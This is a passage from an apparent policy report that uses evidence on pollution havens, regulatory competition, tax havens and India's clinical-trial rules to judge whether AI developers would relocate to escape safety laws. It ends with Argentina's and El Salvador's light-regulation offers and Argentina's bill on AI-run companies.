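Economists call an industry footloose if it can relocate at low cost. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Ederington, Levinson and Minier asked whether averaging across all industries had hidden a strong effect in footloose ones. They applied an equation like the one above to 382 American manufacturing industries between 1978 and 1992.

Their estimate of b across all industries and trading partners was 0.20, with a margin of error that included zero. They then separated trade with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from trade with the rest of the world, and allowed the effect to vary with how hard an industry was to move.

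| Trade or industry | Rise in net imports when pollution costs rise by 10% |
|---|---|
| All industries, all countries | 0.4% |
| All industries, trade with non-OECD countries | about 2% |
| Less mobile industry, all countries | 0.4% |
| Industry of middling mobility, all countries | about 2% |
| More mobile industry, all countries | 3.2% |

The response was eight times as large in a mobile industry as in an immobile one. The result for poorer trading partners is less secure. When Ederington and colleagues grouped countries by the strictness of their environmental rules instead of by OECD membership, the estimate for lax countries fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

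They measured immobility in three ways: the cost of shipping the product, the value of the industry's buildings relative to its sales, and how tightly its plants cluster together. Cement scores high on the first two, while book publishing needs few expensive buildings. When they included all three measures at once, only the value of buildings still made a statistically significant difference. However, their clustering index may also pick up industries that gather around a local resource and could move abroad quite easily.

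Ederington and colleagues found no evidence for a popular explanation of the weak early results, that pollution control is too small a part of most industries' costs to matter. If that were right, the industries with the highest pollution costs should respond most to regulation. Instead, the dirtiest industries looked less responsive than others, apparently because they also tend to have the most expensive plants.

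Ederington and colleagues believe the same reasoning applies to any regulatory change. Training a frontier AI model requires expensive buildings, which makes it hard to move, like cement production. But a finished model costs almost nothing to ship, which makes it easier to move than anything in their data. A business running a small model on rented computers faces neither obstacle, so it should be much more likely than a frontier developer to move in response to regulation.

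The comparison with cement also has a weakness. Heavy plant discourages a company from moving because it would have to pay for a second one. A frontier developer that is expanding has to pay for new data centres wherever it builds them, so its existing ones give it less reason to build the next at home. But a company will hesitate to invest billions in a foreign site if it expects the difference in rules to disappear within a few years.

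### Where companies invested

Studies of foreign investment address relocation more directly than studies of trade, because they track companies rather than goods. Eskeland and Harrison tested whether foreign investment in four possible havens (Mexico, Venezuela, Morocco and Côte d'Ivoire) went disproportionately into industries with high pollution control costs in the United States. They controlled for factors including wages, import competition, restrictions on foreign investors and the size of the local market.

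"Moving to Greener Pastures? Multinationals and the Pollution Haven Hypothesis" found no consistent relationship between pollution-control costs and foreign investment in four developing countries. Industries with high pollution-control costs attracted more foreign investment in Côte d'Ivoire and less in Venezuela, but both results disappeared when fixed effects were added. A large domestic market was the biggest attraction in all four countries. There was weak evidence that foreign investors favoured industries with heavy air pollution, but they tended to favour industries with less water pollution. In the three countries with suitable data, foreign-owned plants used less energy than comparable local ones and relied more on electricity.

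Eskeland and Harrison also examined American investment abroad between 1982 and 1993. Pollution control cost the average industry 1.3% of value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services. In their simplest estimates, doubling that cost would have moved the distribution of foreign investment towards dirtier industries by half of 1% at most. This effect did not appear consistently when they added controls. Their data did not record which countries received the money, so they could have missed a shift towards poor countries.

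Hanna (2006), in *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI*, made a better comparison by testing whether American multinationals expanded abroad when more of their American plants came under strict air pollution rules. The study used confidential government data for 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 led to national limits for four air pollutants. In counties that exceed a limit, plants emitting that pollutant must install costly equipment and undergo close supervision, while existing plants in other counties are almost free of such rules. Officials review each county's status every year, so the rules can differ between companies in the same industry and can change for one company from year to year.

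*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) estimates that US environmental rules caused regulated multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3%. An earlier version of the paper also estimates a 9% increase in their foreign output. This is good evidence that regulation can cause companies to invest abroad. But the total increase in foreign assets equalled only about 0.6% of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries, and the heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries.

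Hanna's estimate is probably too low for a rule that applied equally across the country. Under the Clean Air Act, a company could also escape strict rules by moving to a cleaner county, and the estimate does not count such moves. Some companies might still have preferred to go abroad, because a county with light rules could face strict ones later. A developer choosing between Texas and another country would have the same worry about a future federal law.

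Moves within the United States seem to have been much more common. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite an estimate by List and colleagues that a county's chance of attracting a new plant halved when it went from light rules to strict ones. They also cite Greenstone's estimate that strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to other counties over 15 years. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties. Taylor warns against applying such results to moves between countries, because skilled workers and capital move easily between American counties, while the United States and a poor country have very different amounts of both.

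### The size of the effect

More recent data show a clearer effect on trade. Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness*, studied trade among 31 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, between 1990 and 2006. Karlsson used a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from their economic size and the costs of trading with each other relative to trading with everyone else. Karlsson then tested whether a country exports less when its environmental policy becomes stricter than the importing country's.

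Across all manufacturing, the relative strictness of environmental regulation made no measurable difference to exports. In the five most polluting industries, a 10% increase in relative strictness reduced exports by 1.1%. When Karlsson examined nine polluting industries separately, the effect was reliable in only three: iron and steel, industrial chemicals and other chemicals. In those three, the same increase reduced exports by about 1.4% on average. The result for the five industries depends on the model, since it appeared in the fullest version only after Karlsson accounted for the general growth of international trade.

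Karlsson notes that earlier researchers had classified all three industries as footloose because they depend less on local raw materials, although a steelworks is expensive to build. Ederington and colleagues judge how footloose an industry is mainly by the cost of its plant. Frontier training is footloose by the first definition, since it needs no local ore or timber, but not by the second, since its facilities are expensive to build.

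Karlsson suggests that pollution haven effects may have grown since 1990 because trade became much easier. If so, studies from the 1970s and 1980s understate how readily companies respond to regulation now.

The effects are still small compared with other influences. Dechezleprêtre and Sato judged that environmental rules had a negligible influence on where trade and investment go compared with market conditions and the quality of local workers. Their later journal review, *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2017), found significant adverse effects on trade, jobs and plant location in the short run, particularly in some polluting and energy-intensive industries, but described them as small relative to general trends in production. The research therefore supports a pollution haven effect in some industries, but gives little support to the idea that weak rules draw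 whole industries to poor countries.

The small effects may partly reflect how governments designed the rules. The European Union gave heavy industry most of its carbon permits free, partly to prevent "carbon leakage", in which production and its emissions move to countries without a carbon price. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that the leniency of most environmental policies may be another reason, and they do not rule out larger effects in future if countries' efforts diverge significantly. Carbon is a closer parallel to AI than smoke is, because carbon emissions do the same damage from anywhere and a dangerous model might too, whereas the air at home gets cleaner when a smoky factory leaves.

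### What AI safety rules cost by comparison

The cost of complying with AI laws can be compared with the cost of pollution control. American manufacturers spent about 1% of their materials costs on pollution control in the data used by Ederington and colleagues, and 1.3% of value added in Eskeland and Harrison's. In the most polluting industries, the cost stayed below 10% of value added, at about 5% for paper mills and 8% for some chemical plants. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that pollution control accounted for between 1% and 5% of manufacturers' capital spending across the OECD in 2000.

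No official survey measures what developers spend to comply with AI safety rules, as the Census Bureau's did for pollution. A comparable burden would be 1.3% of revenue, or $130 million for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. Assuming each compliance employee costs $500,000 a year, that would pay for 260 people. For a company just above the American laws' $500 million revenue threshold, 1.3% would be about $6.5 million, enough for 13 people.

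Revenue overstates value added, which excludes the large sums developers pay cloud companies for computing. If half the larger company's revenue went to suppliers, 1.3% of its value added would be $65 million, enough for 130 people.

The American laws' reporting and audit duties seem unlikely to occupy 130 people at a large developer, although they could plausibly occupy 13 at a small one. These counts should also include only the work that the laws add. The leading developers were testing their models for dangerous abilities and publishing safety frameworks before any state required it, and they would probably continue if the laws were repealed.

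The present laws therefore probably cost a large developer a smaller share of its value added than pollution control cost the average American manufacturer, and most industries hardly responded to that cost. Even if frontier AI were as responsive as the more mobile industries in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, a rule that raised costs by one percentage point would increase net imports by about 1.5% of the industry's sales, which would matter to the companies concerned but would not be an exodus.

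This estimate leaves out costs that do not appear in a compliance budget. A developer may fear that a published report will help its rivals or that an incident notice will bring a lawsuit. Pollution surveys missed similar costs, as well as some benefits to established companies. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite Ryan's finding that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required certification and testing that added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a new cement plant, but did not raise the running costs of existing plants. This made the older companies more competitive. Large AI developers might likewise find that compulsory audits discourage newcomers, which would give them a reason to stay.

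### Rules that impose a delay or a ban

A compulsory wait might require little spending on staff and equipment but lose a developer a great deal of time. The AI Futures Project did not estimate the financial cost of the two-month delay it forecast, but a rough calculation is possible.

Suppose a developer's revenue grows at a steady annual rate g because its models keep improving. If every improvement arrives d years late, its revenue at any later date will be lower by

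1 − (1 + g)^(−d)

With revenue doubling every year, g is 1. A two-month delay makes d one-sixth, and the loss is about 11%.

| Annual growth in revenue | Revenue lost at any later date from a two-month delay |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3% |
| 100% | 11% |
| 200% | 17% |

For a company that is doubling its revenue each year, a delay would be a much larger burden than reporting duties. It would be comparable to the burden of pollution control on the dirtiest industries, and many times that on the average industry. The comparison is rough, because a share of revenue differs from a share of value added, and a delay would postpone some of the developer's spending as well as its income.

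The true loss depends on whether the company's rivals must also wait. If every developer has to wait, customers have no better product to switch to, and much of the revenue may only be delayed. If one competitor is exempt, customers can switch to it, and the loss could be far greater than the table suggests. A waiting rule would therefore give developers the strongest reason to move if it covered only some of the leading companies. But a developer would also lose time by moving. If relocation set its research back by a year, it would have to avoid six two-month delays to make up the lost time.

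A ban on a training run is even harder to compare with pollution costs, because the regressions measure the effect of cost increases of a few percent and can't safely be extended to a rule that removes the whole return on an investment. The closest evidence in this literature comes from an all-or-nothing rule in the Clean Air Act. A company that modified part of an old plant had to bring the entire plant up to modern standards. Taylor describes a study of plants in New York State in which List, Millimet and McHone estimated that the rule led an average of three plants in each strictly regulated county to give up a modification. This was a large response, since the average county saw only one modification a year.

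The owners avoided the rule without moving, by leaving their old plants as they were. AI developers might do something similar if a law applied only above a certain amount of computation. They could train a model just below the threshold, or keep improving an old one instead of starting a new run. Either would be cheaper than leaving the country, so a strict rule might change what developers build before it leads them to move.

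### When a few companies make up the industry

Pollution studies estimate averages over many industries or companies. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the risk can be very different even if the average is the same.

Suppose an industry has 500 companies of equal size, and a new rule gives each a 0.6% chance of leaving. About three will leave, and the industry will lose about 0.6% of its capacity. If the industry has only five companies, each with the same chance of leaving, the expected loss is still 0.6%. But there is about a 97% chance that all five stay and the industry loses nothing, and about a 3% chance that at least one leaves and the industry loses a fifth or more of its capacity.

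The companies' decisions would also depend on one another, because one departure would put pressure on the others to follow. The harm might be out of proportion to the number that leave, since a single developer working without safeguards could build a model capable of causing a catastrophe, whereas one factory among hundreds adds only a little pollution wherever it goes.

Hanna's results suggest that large companies deserve particular attention, since larger multinationals accounted for much of the increase in foreign investment. But the data cover American multinationals that expanded abroad while keeping their base in the United States, so they provide little evidence about companies that move their headquarters to try to escape American law.

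Researchers cannot yet repeat these studies for AI because they have too little data. Ederington and colleagues had 3,818 observations, whereas California's law has been in force for less than a year and applies to only a few companies. How likely any one of them is to leave depends on how much computing power that company could obtain elsewhere, which of its staff would move, and whether its government would let it go.

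## Whether governments lower standards to compete

Governments may weaken their rules even if few companies would move in response, because they act on what they expect companies to do. Research on pollution havens tracks what companies do, so it can't show how governments behave. Other researchers have asked whether governments change their rules when their rivals do, and in which direction.

### Four theories of regulatory competition

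The most optimistic theory comes from the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns competing for residents. Each town offers its own combination of taxes and services, and households move to the one that suits them best. A town that charges high taxes for bad schools loses people until it improves. Millimet's survey of the evidence, *Environmental Federalism* (2014), lists seven assumptions behind this result, including that households can move freely and that one town's choices don't affect people in another.

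Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab reached a similar result in 1988 for governments that compete for companies. A weaker pollution rule attracts investment, which raises local wages, but residents breathe dirtier air. A government that cares about their welfare stops weakening the rule when the harm from extra pollution would outweigh the extra wages. But if some of the pollution drifts across the border, the government ignores the harm to people outside it and makes the rule too weak.

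This model fits frontier AI poorly because much of the possible harm would occur in other countries. Oates and Schwab also assume that many small jurisdictions compete in a large market for capital, whereas a handful of AI developers can bargain with governments one at a time.

The pessimistic theory is the race to the bottom, which the two-country game illustrated earlier.

David Vogel, a political scientist, pointed out in the 1990s that competition can also spread strict rules. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers had to meet them to sell cars in the state. Once they had redesigned their cars, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. This "California effect" depends on companies wanting to sell in the stricter market, so it should be strongest for rules about products. A rule about how a factory operates gives foreign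 factories no such reason to change, even if they sell to the same customers.

Gareth Porter suggested a fourth possibility in 1999, that poor countries are "stuck at the bottom". Their governments don't lower their standards, which are already weak, but they also don't raise them as industry grows and pollution gets worse, because they fear losing business to countries that keep theirs low.

Porter's theory may be the most relevant to AI, because most emerging economies have few AI rules to weaken. A government that drops a draft AI law to please investors leaves its people less protected than they would have been, even though it has not lowered any existing standard.

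### How researchers test for a race

The usual test estimates an equation like this:

r_i = ρ Σ w_ij r_j + βx_i + ε_i

Here r_i is the strictness of state i's rules, and r_j is that of each rival's. The weight w_ij measures how closely i competes with j. The weights for each state normally add to one, so the sum is a weighted average of its rivals' strictness. The term x_i covers the state's own features, such as its income and politics, and ε_i covers everything else. The coefficient ρ (rho) measures how strongly a state responds to its rivals.

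Suppose state A has two rivals, B with a weight of 0.75 and C with a weight of 0.25, and ρ is 0.4. If B cuts its strictness score from 60 to 50 and C's score stays the same, the rivals' weighted average falls by 7.5 points and A's score falls by 3. If B instead raises its score to 70, A's score rises by 3. Because ρ is the same in both cases, a positive ρ shows that states depend on one another, but not that they are racing downwards.

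The size of ρ also affects how far standards fall. Suppose A and B are each other's only rival and ρ is 0.4. If A weakens its rules by 10 points, B responds with a cut of 4, A cuts by another 1.6, and so on, until A ends up about 11.9 points lower and B about 4.8 lower. As long as ρ is below one, the responses shrink and the race stops, possibly well before either state has abandoned its rules.

It is difficult to estimate how strongly government A's rules respond to government B's, because B is also responding to A. Researchers often deal with this by using B's characteristics, such as its income, as instrumental variables for its rules. They also have to rule out shared causes, since a recession or a scandal may lead several governments to change their rules at once.

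Millimet suggests that states may respond because they are competing for investment, reacting to pollution from neighbouring states, or worrying about voters who compare them with their neighbours (which economists call yardstick competition). All three produce a positive ρ, so even a reliable estimate does not show why states respond.

Researchers find the direction of the race by letting ρ differ between states that start out stricter than their rivals and states that start out laxer. In a race to the bottom, strict states weaken their rules to match lax rivals, while lax states have no reason to follow strict ones. In a race to the top, lax states tighten their rules to match strict rivals, and the strict states don't respond to lax ones.

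| Pattern | Does a state stricter than its rivals respond to them? | Does a state laxer than its rivals respond to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Yes | No |
| Race to the top | No | Yes |
| Interdependence in both directions | Yes | Yes |

These tests are poor at detecting governments whose standards stay low, because most of the tests rely on changes over time. If every poor country keeps a score of 20 for a decade, there is no change to explain, and the figures would look the same whether the governments feared losing investment or had no interest in regulating.

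### What American states did

The United States is a good place for these tests because its states compete for the same companies and share responsibility for enforcing federal pollution law. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet studied the 48 contiguous states from 1977 to 1994, excluding 1987. They measured strictness by comparing what manufacturers spent on pollution control with the amount expected from the state's mix of industries. States responded to their neighbours only if they had started out laxer than those neighbours, which fits a race to the top.

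Studies disagree on how US states adjust their environmental enforcement in response to competing states. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, examined how often 23 states penalised surface mines. States reduced enforcement when they were stricter than their competitors, but did not increase it when they were more lenient. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined inspections and penalties under federal air, water and waste laws. According to Millimet's survey, Konisky found that states responded in both directions, and that a 10% change in competitors' enforcement was associated with a 5% to 15% change in a state's own.

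| Study | What it measured | Period | Which states responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredriksson and Millimet | Companies' spending on pollution control | 1977–1994 | Those laxer than their neighbours |
| Woods | Enforcement at surface mines | 1987–1999 | Those stricter than their competitors |
| Konisky | Enforcement of air, water and waste law | 1985–2000 | Both |

The political scientists Konisky and Woods have since studied a longer record together. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* covers 35 years of enforcement of mining and air pollution rules and finds the asymmetric pattern that a race to the bottom would produce. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents.

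This is the best evidence of a race to the bottom among American states, and it concerns enforcement. An agency can inspect less without a change in the law, and voters are less likely to notice. The same would be true of AI. A country could adopt a respectable AI law and attract developers by letting them know that it would not check compliance.

Federal law also limited how far states could lower their standards to compete, because it set minimums that no state could openly abandon. When President Reagan gave the states more discretion in the early 1980s, emissions did not rise as the theory of a race to the bottom would predict. John List and Shelby Gerking found some evidence that sulphur dioxide emissions fell. Arik Levinson found that states responded to one another about as much after 1981 as before. Countries competing for AI developers are not bound by comparable minimum standards.

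A government may also weaken its rules because it cannot match a rival's spending. Fredriksson, List and Millimet modelled how each state's environmental rules, taxes and public spending respond to all three policies in neighbouring states, and found that states lowered their pollution standards when their neighbours spent more. In the competition for data centres, rich countries can offer subsidies and infrastructure that poorer ones can't afford, but weakening rules costs a poorer country's treasury nothing at first.

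Economic weakness alone is a poor guide to whether a government will compete by deregulating. In *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), Konisky tested whether states' responses to such competition could be predicted from the size and growth of their economies, the mobility of their industries and how polluting those industries were. Smaller states were modestly more responsive, but the other features did not help to predict which states would respond.

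Surveys of officials help explain the statistics. In 2005 Konisky wrote to 1,459 senior managers in state environmental agencies, and about a third replied. According to Millimet, more than 60% said that other states' actions influenced their own state's. More than 70% thought environmental rules were fairly or very important to companies choosing a location, though they ranked transport, labour, customers, taxes and raw materials higher.

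Almost 60% of the officials said that concern for industry had been fairly or very important in discouraging or opposing a stricter standard. More than a quarter said the same about a decision to allow more pollution. If these officials are typical, competition more often prevents governments from tightening their rules than it leads them to weaken them. Porter's theory was about poor countries, but officials in a rich country seem to show the same caution.

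Millimet finds much stronger evidence that governments respond to one another than that environmental rules affect where companies go. He thinks yardstick competition, in which voters judge their government by comparing it with its neighbors, may be a more likely explanation than a mistaken belief that companies will leave. Either way, a developer's threat to move can change a law even if the developer would never move.

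*Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) tested whether California had an unusually large influence on other states' pollution control spending, and found at best a minor one. California's immediate neighbours did not seem to follow its lead. This doesn't refute Vogel's account of car exhaust, because the spending was on factories, and a factory in Ohio can sell goods in California without meeting its rules. But it suggests that a strict rule on how developers train their models would not spread by example alone.

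### Labour standards and corporate tax

Comparisons between countries are more relevant to AI havens, since countries have no federal government above them. *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) followed 135 countries over 17 years and found that a country's labour standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere, in rich and poor countries alike. The link was clearer in how well governments enforced workers' rights than in the laws themselves, which matches the American evidence on enforcement.

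Davies and Vadlamannati describe their result as a response to cuts, but the same positive correlation would also mean that improvements spread. The correlation could also partly reflect worldwide trends that affected every country at once. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi have since re-examined whether trade competition caused a decline, in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*. The labour evidence is therefore a good reason to expect interdependence between countries, but a weaker reason to expect a race to the bottom.

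Countries also follow one another towards stricter standards. Ronald Davies and Helen Naughton studied 139 countries' decisions to join 110 environmental treaties between 1980 and 1999. When a country's neighbours joined 10% more treaties, it joined about 1.5% more itself. Millimet reports that the effect came from rich OECD countries, whose decisions influenced both rich and poor countries. This is modest evidence of a race to the top, because a government can join a treaty without enforcing its terms.

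Governments compete more clearly over corporate tax. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2001) estimated how each country's tax rate responded to the others', using data from 21 rich countries between 1983 and 1999, when headline rates were falling. They found competition over all three tax measures they tested. It was strongest over the headline rate and the effective average rate, the share of a typical project's profit that goes in tax.

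The published version, *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (2008), separates competition for investment from competition for profits. A multinational can build a factory where tax on additional investment is low and report its profits where the headline rate is low. It can move its reported profits without moving the factory, and an AI company can similarly change its place of incorporation without moving its facilities.

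*What do we know about corporate tax competition?* (Devereux and Loretz, 2012) reviewed the wider literature and found evidence of competition mostly within the European Union. Small countries seemed to lead it. A small country has little domestic tax revenue to lose when it cuts its rate and much foreign investment to gain.

For now, tax cuts are also a more effective way to attract developers than lax safety rules, unless their home government has banned something they badly want to do. A company with $1 billion in taxable profit saves $100 million a year if its tax rate falls by ten percentage points. Existing AI laws probably cost most developers much less than that.

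Evidence on competition among emerging economies is thinner. In the World Bank study *Racing to the Bottom?*, Wheeler examined air quality in China, Brazil and Mexico, the developing countries that then received the most foreign investment. Soot and dust in their major cities declined as the investment arrived. This counts against the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which more foreign investment means dirtier air. It does not prove that governments resisted pressure to weaken their rules, because air can improve for many reasons.

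### Which countries become tax havens

Only about 15% of countries are tax havens, although every poor country might be expected to become one if low taxes bring investment. *Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) reports that the average haven had about 1.1 million people, compared with 33 million for other countries, and roughly twice their income per person.

Tax havens were also much better governed. Dharmapala and Hines averaged five scores covering political stability, the rule of law, control of corruption, government effectiveness, and citizens' voice in government. They then estimated how this average affected a country's chance of being a haven, holding income, population and location constant. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, moving from Brazil's quality of government to Portugal's raised the chance from 26% to 61%.

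Low taxes seem to attract companies mainly to well-governed countries. Dharmapala and Hines divided 55 countries with American investment into a better-governed half and a worse-governed half. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with 6% to 7% more American-owned assets. In the other half, lower taxes made no measurable difference. A badly governed country that cuts its taxes may lose revenue without attracting investment, because investors still worry about corruption, unreliable courts and sudden changes of policy.

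It is unclear whether good government leads countries to become havens or becoming a haven improves government. Most havens have been havens since at least the early 1980s, so researchers cannot compare their governments before and after they became havens. Becoming a haven might improve a government by bringing in money and lawyers. However, countries with more efficient bureaucracies in the early 1980s were more likely to be havens in 2004, which is consistent with good government coming first.

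A frontier developer would probably care about the quality of government even more than these companies did, because it would be putting billions of dollars of chips under the host government's control, along with a model that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. Light regulation is of little use to a developer if the next minister can cancel it or seize the data centre. The countries whose promises of light regulation are most credible would therefore also be among those best able to regulate well.

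This evidence concerns legal tax planning, and havens for crime may be different. Dharmapala and Hines cite work by Joel Slemrod that found no link between the quality of a country's government and its chance of appearing on an international list of money-laundering centres. The small, illicit AI businesses in Nussbaum's example might therefore settle for a worse-governed country than OpenAI or Google would.

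Tax havens also depend on serving many customers at once. Registering a trust in the Cayman Islands costs $500, plus $500 a year, according to Laffitte's *The market for tax havens*. Licences for offshore financial services brought in 33% of the Caymans' tax revenue in 2020. A small territory can support itself on thousands of such customers without supplying much land or electricity. It could do the same by incorporating AI companies, but frontier training would require power stations for a few customers, any of which might leave.

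### India's clinical trials

India's experience with foreign drug trials is a closer parallel to AI research. Like a training run, a clinical trial is expensive research that a company can do in one country and use to sell a product in many others. Countries also compete to host trials, and they regulate them mainly for safety.

India made itself much more attractive to foreign drug companies in 2005. It amended its drug rules so that companies could run the middle and late stages of a trial there at the same time as in other countries, instead of having to complete each stage abroad first. The World Trade Organization's agreement on patents also became fully binding on India that year. *What empirical research has been undertaken on the ethics of clinical research* records that the number of trials approved by the Indian regulator then rose to a peak in 2010.

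Light regulation was only one of India's attractions for companies running clinical trials. *Issues, challenges, and the way forward in conducting clinical trials among neonates* also mentions low costs, skilled English-speaking researchers and large numbers of patients who had not already taken other drugs, but says that lax regulation helped companies through faster approvals and poor oversight. Nobody has established how many trials would have gone elsewhere if India had enforced strict rules from the start, so India only partly meets the definition of a regulatory haven.

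The harm became a public issue within a few years, when journalists and campaigners reported that researchers had enrolled people without properly obtaining their consent. *How Civil Society Organisations Changed the Regulation of Clinical Trials in India* describes how campaign groups took the government to court through public interest litigation, which allows groups in India to sue on behalf of others. One group, Swasthya Adhikar Manch, complained about irregularities in trials in Bhopal. Others complained about a project involving a vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

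Documents presented to the Supreme Court in 2013 showed that 2,868 people had died during trials between 2005 and 2012. Companies had paid compensation for only 82 of these deaths, or about 3%, according to *Disparate compensation policies for research related injury in an era of multinational trials*. The total counts everyone who died while taking part, including seriously ill patients whose disease may have killed them, so it does not measure how many deaths the trials caused.

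A parliamentary committee had meanwhile found that the regulator had too few staff and resources, enforced its rules poorly and had colluded with the companies it was supposed to supervise, according to *Ethics Standards (HRPP) and Public Partnership (PARTAKE) to Address Clinical Research Concerns*.

In 2013 India's Supreme Court briefly halted approvals of new clinical trials, and the government tightened the rules. Ethics committees had to register with the regulator, and researchers had to video-record patients giving consent. Companies also had to compensate patients if an experimental drug failed to work, even if the patient had received only a placebo. This was a severe rule, because trials are run to find out whether a drug works. Oversight in India had been weak, but its compensation rules were now stricter than those of most other countries.

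Approvals fell sharply between 2010 and 2013. *Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India* (Roy Chaudhury and Mehta, 2016) attributes a drop in research to the court's conditions. But the decline began more than two years before the court imposed them, so they cannot explain all of it. The paper on ethics standards also cites unclear rules and slow approvals as causes, which deterred both Indian and foreign companies. The scandal may have driven companies away before the new rules did.

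The regulator then tried to win the trials back without abandoning the protections. It trained ethics committees, issued detailed guidance on compensation and processed applications faster. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta hoped clearer rules would restore companies' confidence.

The New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules of 2019 followed the same approach. They gave the regulator 90 working days to decide on most applications, and 30 for drugs discovered in India and intended for manufacture and sale there. If the regulator missed the 30-day deadline, the company could go ahead. The rules kept the registered ethics committees and compensation for injuries caused by a trial. But a company no longer had to pay when a drug failed to work, unless the patient had also missed standard treatment that the trial plan required.

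India's weak oversight therefore helped to attract research for about five years before the numbers fell, and for about eight before the government tightened the rules. One case can't show how long such an attraction usually lasts, but it supports the earlier point that a company will hesitate to build abroad to benefit from looser rules that may soon change.

Two features of the Indian case may have shortened the period. The people harmed were Indian patients, whose families and supporters could complain to Indian courts, and those courts were independent enough to act. A frontier model might mainly harm people abroad, who would have less influence over the host government. A country without independent courts might also keep weak rules for longer, though the evidence on tax havens suggests that such a country would find it harder to attract large companies.

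Foreign drug regulators' rules might have been expected to prevent the abuses, because they gave companies that wanted to use Indian results to win approval in richer markets a reason to adopt international procedures in India. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts results from a foreign trial that it did not authorise in advance only if the trial followed good clinical practice, which includes informed consent and review by an independent ethics committee. The agency must also be able to inspect the site if necessary.

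The demands did not ensure that everyone followed those procedures, because they applied only to trials whose results a company wanted to submit abroad, and foreign inspectors could visit only some of the sites. Indian campaigners, members of parliament and judges brought about the tightening of 2013. A large market that required records of how a developer had trained its model abroad could face the same difficulty, because it would depend on the host country to verify them.

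## What Argentina and El Salvador offered, and what followed

Argentina and El Salvador have come closer than other emerging economies to advertising themselves as havens for AI. Argentina's president has promised to leave AI unregulated, and El Salvador has passed a law that protects developers from some claims for damage. Both countries also offer generous tax breaks, so it is hard to know how much investors are responding to the light regulation and how much to the tax breaks.

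### Argentina's promise to leave AI unregulated

Javier Milei, a libertarian economist, became president of Argentina in December 2023 and began courting American technology companies. In May 2024 he visited Silicon Valley to meet the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Apple. That year his adviser Demian Reidel pitched Argentina to AI companies as a "hedge" against regulation in the United States and Europe.

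A company could build a site in Argentina as a hedge while rules at home were still mild, then expand it if those rules became strict. Suppose, with invented figures, that the site costs $500 million and there is a 10% chance that rules at home will become strict enough to make it worth $7 billion. Its expected value is $700 million, so it is worth building. But if there is a 50% chance that Argentina will by then have strict rules of its own, the expected value falls to $350 million, which is less than the site costs. Argentina's pitch therefore depends on how long investors expect its rules to stay light.

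Milei made the offer more explicit in a June 2026 *Financial Times* article, to which Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, contributed. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes the offer's three parts as unregulated AI, a new kind of company and low taxes. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026), Milei warned against "premature and poorly understood regulation" and said that draft legislation already before Congress included a commitment to keep AI unregulated. On 29 May, a few days before the article appeared, the government had sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 company law.

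Argentina had no frontier safety duties to repeal. Its laws do not cover companies' use of AI tools, according to the business newspaper El Cronista. Milei was promising not to introduce rules that California, New York and the EU already had. This resembles Porter's "stuck at the bottom" more than a race to the bottom, except that Milei presents the absence of rules as an attraction.

Argentina's promise to keep AI unregulated is also easy to reverse, because Congress can repeal an ordinary law by passing another. The country holds a presidential election in 2027.

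### Companies without people

Argentine law does not allow a company with no people behind it. El Cronista explains that every partner must have a human identity or a human representative, and that most companies need at least two partners. The government's bill would create a "non-human corporation" operated by AI agents or robots. It could sign contracts and own assets, and human shareholders would be optional.

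Milei's case for the new category rests on limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not have to pay its remaining debts. This rule encourages people to invest in risky ventures. Milei argues that companies run by AI need the same protection because their systems make independent judgements in unpredictable conditions. Someone who had to pay for every mistake such a system made might never start the business.

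The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper, asking what would deter a non-human corporation from breaking the law, since it would have no human chief executive who could go to prison. He warned that such companies could hire, invest, sue and make donations without human participation, and might end up in effect ruling a country's people.

The objection is serious. If an AI-run company with $100,000 in assets causes $5 million of damage, its victims can recover at most $100,000. The same would be true of many human-run companies, but their shareholders would lose their investment, and directors who had committed a crime could face prosecution. A company with neither shareholders nor directors may have nobody with a reason to prevent the damage.

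The bill goes less far than Milei's article suggests. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites legal analyses of the draft which found that even its most autonomous type of company would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. That type is modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which runs on rules recorded in a blockchain. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

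These requirements answer only part of Harari's objection. Victims could pursue the promoter over debts from the company's founding, but if the promoter's liability ends there, they could claim only against the company's own assets after a later accident. A representative who signs documents may also have little control over what the AI system does.

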